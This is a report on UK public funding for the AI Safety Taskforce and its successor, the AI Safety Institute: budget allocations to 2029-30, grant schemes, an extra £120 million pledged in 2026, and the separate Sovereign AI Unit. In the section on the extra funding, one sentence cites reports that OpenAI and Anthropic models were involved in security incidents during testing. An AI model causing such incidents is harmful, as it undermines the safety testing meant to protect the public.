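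The Taskforce could not have kept building leading models for long, even if ministers had wanted it to. By December 2023 they did not want a state-built model. When an MP asked Donelan whether public investment in computing was a first step towards a sovereign language model, she answered "No" and said the priority was to use AI well in public services. The government later put far more money into sovereign AI. In June 2026, in the exchange *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a minister gave the total as £1.6 billion, 16 times the Taskforce's sum, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for hardware.

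Pay was the other weak point, because the Taskforce had to rely on people willing to earn less than the companies paid. Hogarth worked unpaid. Donelan told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that, by some accounts, so few people truly understood the most advanced models that they would fit into one train carriage.

The usual reply is that testing a model costs far less than building it, because the company has already paid for the training. The Taskforce's first months support this. According to Donelan, it had evaluated some existing models in time to demonstrate the results at the Bletchley summit. The summit took place less than five months after Hogarth's appointment, and the Taskforce's team was much smaller than any leading company's.

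Good testing is still expensive because finding a system's real limits takes skilled people and a lot of computing. DSIT warned that evaluators can underestimate what a system can do. The Institute was to get priority access to the AI Research Resource, so part of the cost of its tests would fall outside the £100 million. DSIT also said that the Institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

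Testing also depends on access to models, which money alone does not secure. The minister who gave the £1.6 billion figure also said that the Institute was one of the few organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The next speaker pointed out that President Trump had since given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. The British Institute at first relied only on the companies' promises, whereas the EU has chosen to rely on law, and its AI Office has been able to demand access to a model where necessary since August 2026.

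## How the funding carried over into the AI Safety Institute

When the AI Safety Institute replaced the Taskforce on 2 November 2023, it took over only the safety research and evaluations. The search for public-sector uses of AI and the work on national capability stayed in DSIT. In its policy paper, DSIT called these two areas "policy functions", meaning work for civil servants who advise ministers and design programmes.

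The Institute kept the Taskforce's research team, its chair Ian Hogarth and its advisory board. DSIT also planned to ask the AI companies to give the Institute the access to models that they had promised the Taskforce. DSIT did not name a team, a head or a budget for the two policy functions, although ministers had said in April that the £100 million was for similar work.

DSIT did not publish how it divided the remaining money, but most of it probably went to the Institute. The department promised to continue the Taskforce's funding, rather than just a share of it, for the Institute. In its 2024-25 Main Estimate memorandum, DSIT described the money from other departments as contributions to the Institute. DSIT could still have kept a few million pounds for pilots or for work on national capability.

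### What the government promised

Sunak's government promised to keep funding the Institute after the £100 million ran out, but did not promise £100 million a year. According to DSIT's policy paper, the Institute would receive as much as the Taskforce was due to get in 2024-25, every year until the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show it still needed that much public money. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a press release from the same day, mentioned Sunak's commitment to invest until the end of the decade but not the amount or the condition.

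The value of this promise depends on how much the Taskforce was due to receive in 2024-25. DSIT does not seem to have published that figure, only the £6.5 million rise in other departments' contributions.

People often give the 2024-25 figure as about £50 million, which is £100 million split equally over two years. That is plausible, but an equal split would be a little surprising for a body that only began hiring in the summer of 2023 and gave back £10 million of its first year's budget. If DSIT planned for a slow start, the 2024-25 figure could have been £60 million or more. It could also have been less than £50 million if ministers meant the "initial" sum to last beyond March 2025.

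The 2023 promise did not bind later governments, and Parliament votes on departments' money every year. Labour won the July 2024 general election, so a different party decided all later allocations. DSIT called these allocations "continued investment" and did not mention the promise when it published them.

### The allocations up to 2029-30

In April 2025, DSIT allocated the Institute £66 million for 2025-26 (*DSIT research and development (R&D) allocations for 2025/2026*, DSIT, 2025). Two months later, the Institute received £240 million in the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October, DSIT divided the £240 million equally over four years (*DSIT R&D plans to 2029/2030*, DSIT, 2025).

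| Financial year | Allocation | Value in 2025-26 prices, if inflation is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | £66 million | £66 million |
| 2026-27 | £60 million | £59 million |
| 2027-28 | £60 million | £58 million |
| 2028-29 | £60 million | £57 million |
| 2029-30 | £60 million | £55 million |

These plans cut the Institute's budget by 9% in cash terms after 2025-26. The last column assumes, for illustration, that inflation matches the Bank of England's 2% target. The Institute's budget in 2029-30 would then be worth about 16% less than in 2025-26. The effect could be larger, since AI researchers' pay may rise faster than prices in general.

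Of the nine organisations and programmes that DSIT listed, only the Institute and the UK's contribution to EU programmes were due to get less in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. UKRI, the main public research funder, was due to get 13% more. DSIT explained the EU reduction in detail, attributing it partly to the end of a temporary scheme.

DSIT said only that the Institute's money was for "planned activity to maintain current operations". It is hard to see how the Institute could maintain its operations with 9% less money, unless the 2025-26 budget included one-off costs or DSIT expected savings. DSIT warned that all its figures were "a guide", because it might move money between years or take it from programmes that underspent.

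We can't tell whether these plans kept the 2023 promise without the missing 2024-25 figure. If it was £50 million, £60 million a year was 20% more in cash and, with 2% annual inflation, would still be worth about 9% more in 2029-30. If it was £66 million, the Institute would receive £6 million less than promised in each of the last four years. The five allocations average £61 million a year, so the government would have kept its promise on average over the five years if the 2024-25 figure was £61 million or less.

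The later allocations may look too low beside the Taskforce's 2024-25 funding. They cover only research and development, and DSIT did not say whether they include other departments' contributions, while the Taskforce's funding may have included both those contributions and ordinary running costs.

### Staff, testing and computing

By the end of 2025-26 the Institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). That was over three times as many as in May 2024. It had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and made agreements with the main companies for access to them. It had also released Inspect, free software that other organisations use for their own tests.

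Employing 100 technical staff at £200,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost £20 million, less than a third of the £66 million. AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The rest of the money presumably goes on computing, contractors and grants, but DSIT did not divide the allocation between them.

Much of the Institute's computing still comes from outside its budget. DSIT counts the AI Research Resource, which the government described in November 2023 as a £300 million network, as part of UKRI's budget. AISI now says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing, a figure that includes the national exascale supercomputer programme. The Institute's capacity to run large tests could therefore grow even while its own budget shrinks.

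It is not clear how much of the £66 million the Institute spent. In the expenditure overview of its 2025-26 accounts, DSIT reported £198 million for the budget line that had held the Institute's money in earlier years, without separating the Institute from the other programmes. DSIT spent £132.4 million less capital than planned. Its list of the main reasons included a £21.3 million underspend in its AI Group, which it blamed on the supercomputer project, but did not include the Institute. This suggests the Institute did not underspend by much, but the evidence is weak because DSIT left about £28 million of the total underspend unexplained.

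### Grants to outside researchers

The Institute has set up at least three grant schemes. The first was for "systemic" safety, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI rather than changing the models. Michelle Donelan announced it in 2024 in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. One suggested topic was how to stop online platforms from spreading fake images.

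The first phase offered £4 million for about 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. That averages about £200,000 per project, which is the limit that Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, gave Parliament in October 2024.

The second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in 2025 with £5 million, as DIGIT reported. It funds research on subjects such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Each project can again receive up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so the full sum would pay for at least 25 projects. The third and largest scheme, the Alignment Project, is worth up to £15 million.

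The Alignment Project is the scheme most likely to include partners' money, because the Institute runs it as a consortium. The Institute says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants, a word that could cover money from other organisations. It ran the systemic safety scheme with two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. Any money they contributed to the £8.5 million would also have been public, but not from the Institute's budget. The reports on the Challenge Fund mention no partner contributing to the £5 million.

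Together the three schemes are worth up to £28.5 million, which the Institute is paying out over several years. Even if all of this came from the Institute's own budget, it would be less than half of one year's allocation. The Institute therefore seems to spend most of its money on its own staff and tests.

### The extra £120 million

For most of 2026 there was little sign that the planned cut would change. In March a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the Institute's capacity and resources. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, listed the Institute's international partnerships, including agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts, but did not mention money. In July DSIT repeated the £240 million figure in its accounts.

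Andy Burnham's government, formed that summer, then pledged an additional £120 million for the Institute. The Treasury announced the funding on 24 October, four days before the Budget, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the decision to growing concern about AI safety after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing.

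The Treasury announced the £120 million without dividing it by year. If the money comes on top of the £240 million and covers the same four years, it raises the Institute's funding by half, to an average of £90 million a year. If it starts in 2027-28 and lasts until 2029-30, the Institute will have £100 million a year in that period, as much as the Taskforce's entire initial funding. In both cases, the Institute gets a large increase instead of the planned cut.

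The increase also makes the missing 2024-25 figure less important. It would bring the Institute's average funding from 2025-26 to 2029-30 to £85 million a year. The 2023 promise would be worth more than that only if over £85 million of the Taskforce's £100 million was for 2024-25. That would leave less than £15 million for its first year, when other departments alone contributed £20.25 million. So the government will almost certainly have kept the promise overall, provided that the £100 million covered two years and the Institute receives the new money by March 2030.

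The £120 million has been announced, but the Treasury still has to put it into the yearly budgets that Parliament approves. In November 2026 AISI's website still listed its funding as £66 million per financial year, rather than the £60 million in DSIT's plan for 2026-27. The Institute may have received more than planned, but the website's figure is probably out of date. The site also still placed the Institute in DSIT, which the government had decided to abolish in July.

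The Institute also no longer receives most of the new money for AI security. HM Treasury announced three other programmes in the same package:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and businesses
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield"

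The Institute's £120 million is about 29% of the £415 million total. The £100 million for the laboratory is unrelated to the £100 million for the 2023 Taskforce.

### A separate budget for national capability

When DSIT separated the aim of strengthening British AI capability from the Taskforce's safety work in 2023, it kept that aim as a policy function. In the 2025 Spending Review, the government gave it a separate budget, promising up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that would work with the state-owned British Business Bank to support "national AI champions", Civil Service World reported. DSIT set up the unit in November 2025.

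The Sovereign AI Unit's budget was about twice the £240 million that the same Spending Review gave the Institute. In October 2026 HM Treasury added £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, through which the government invests directly in British AI companies. That is half of what the Treasury added for the Institute, so the gap between the two budgets has narrowed.

Ministers justify the spending in similar terms to those of April 2023. When the Treasury announced the extra money, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". But the government is now investing in private companies, whereas the 2023 plan relied on infrastructure and public procurement.

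The other policy function, finding uses for AI in public services, went mainly to the government's digital teams. DSIT reported in its 2025-26 accounts that Consult, a tool that analyses the public's responses to government consultations, had saved £200,000 and 2,418 hours of staff time on three consultations. DSIT listed Consult among the products built inside the department and described its use separately from the Institute's work.
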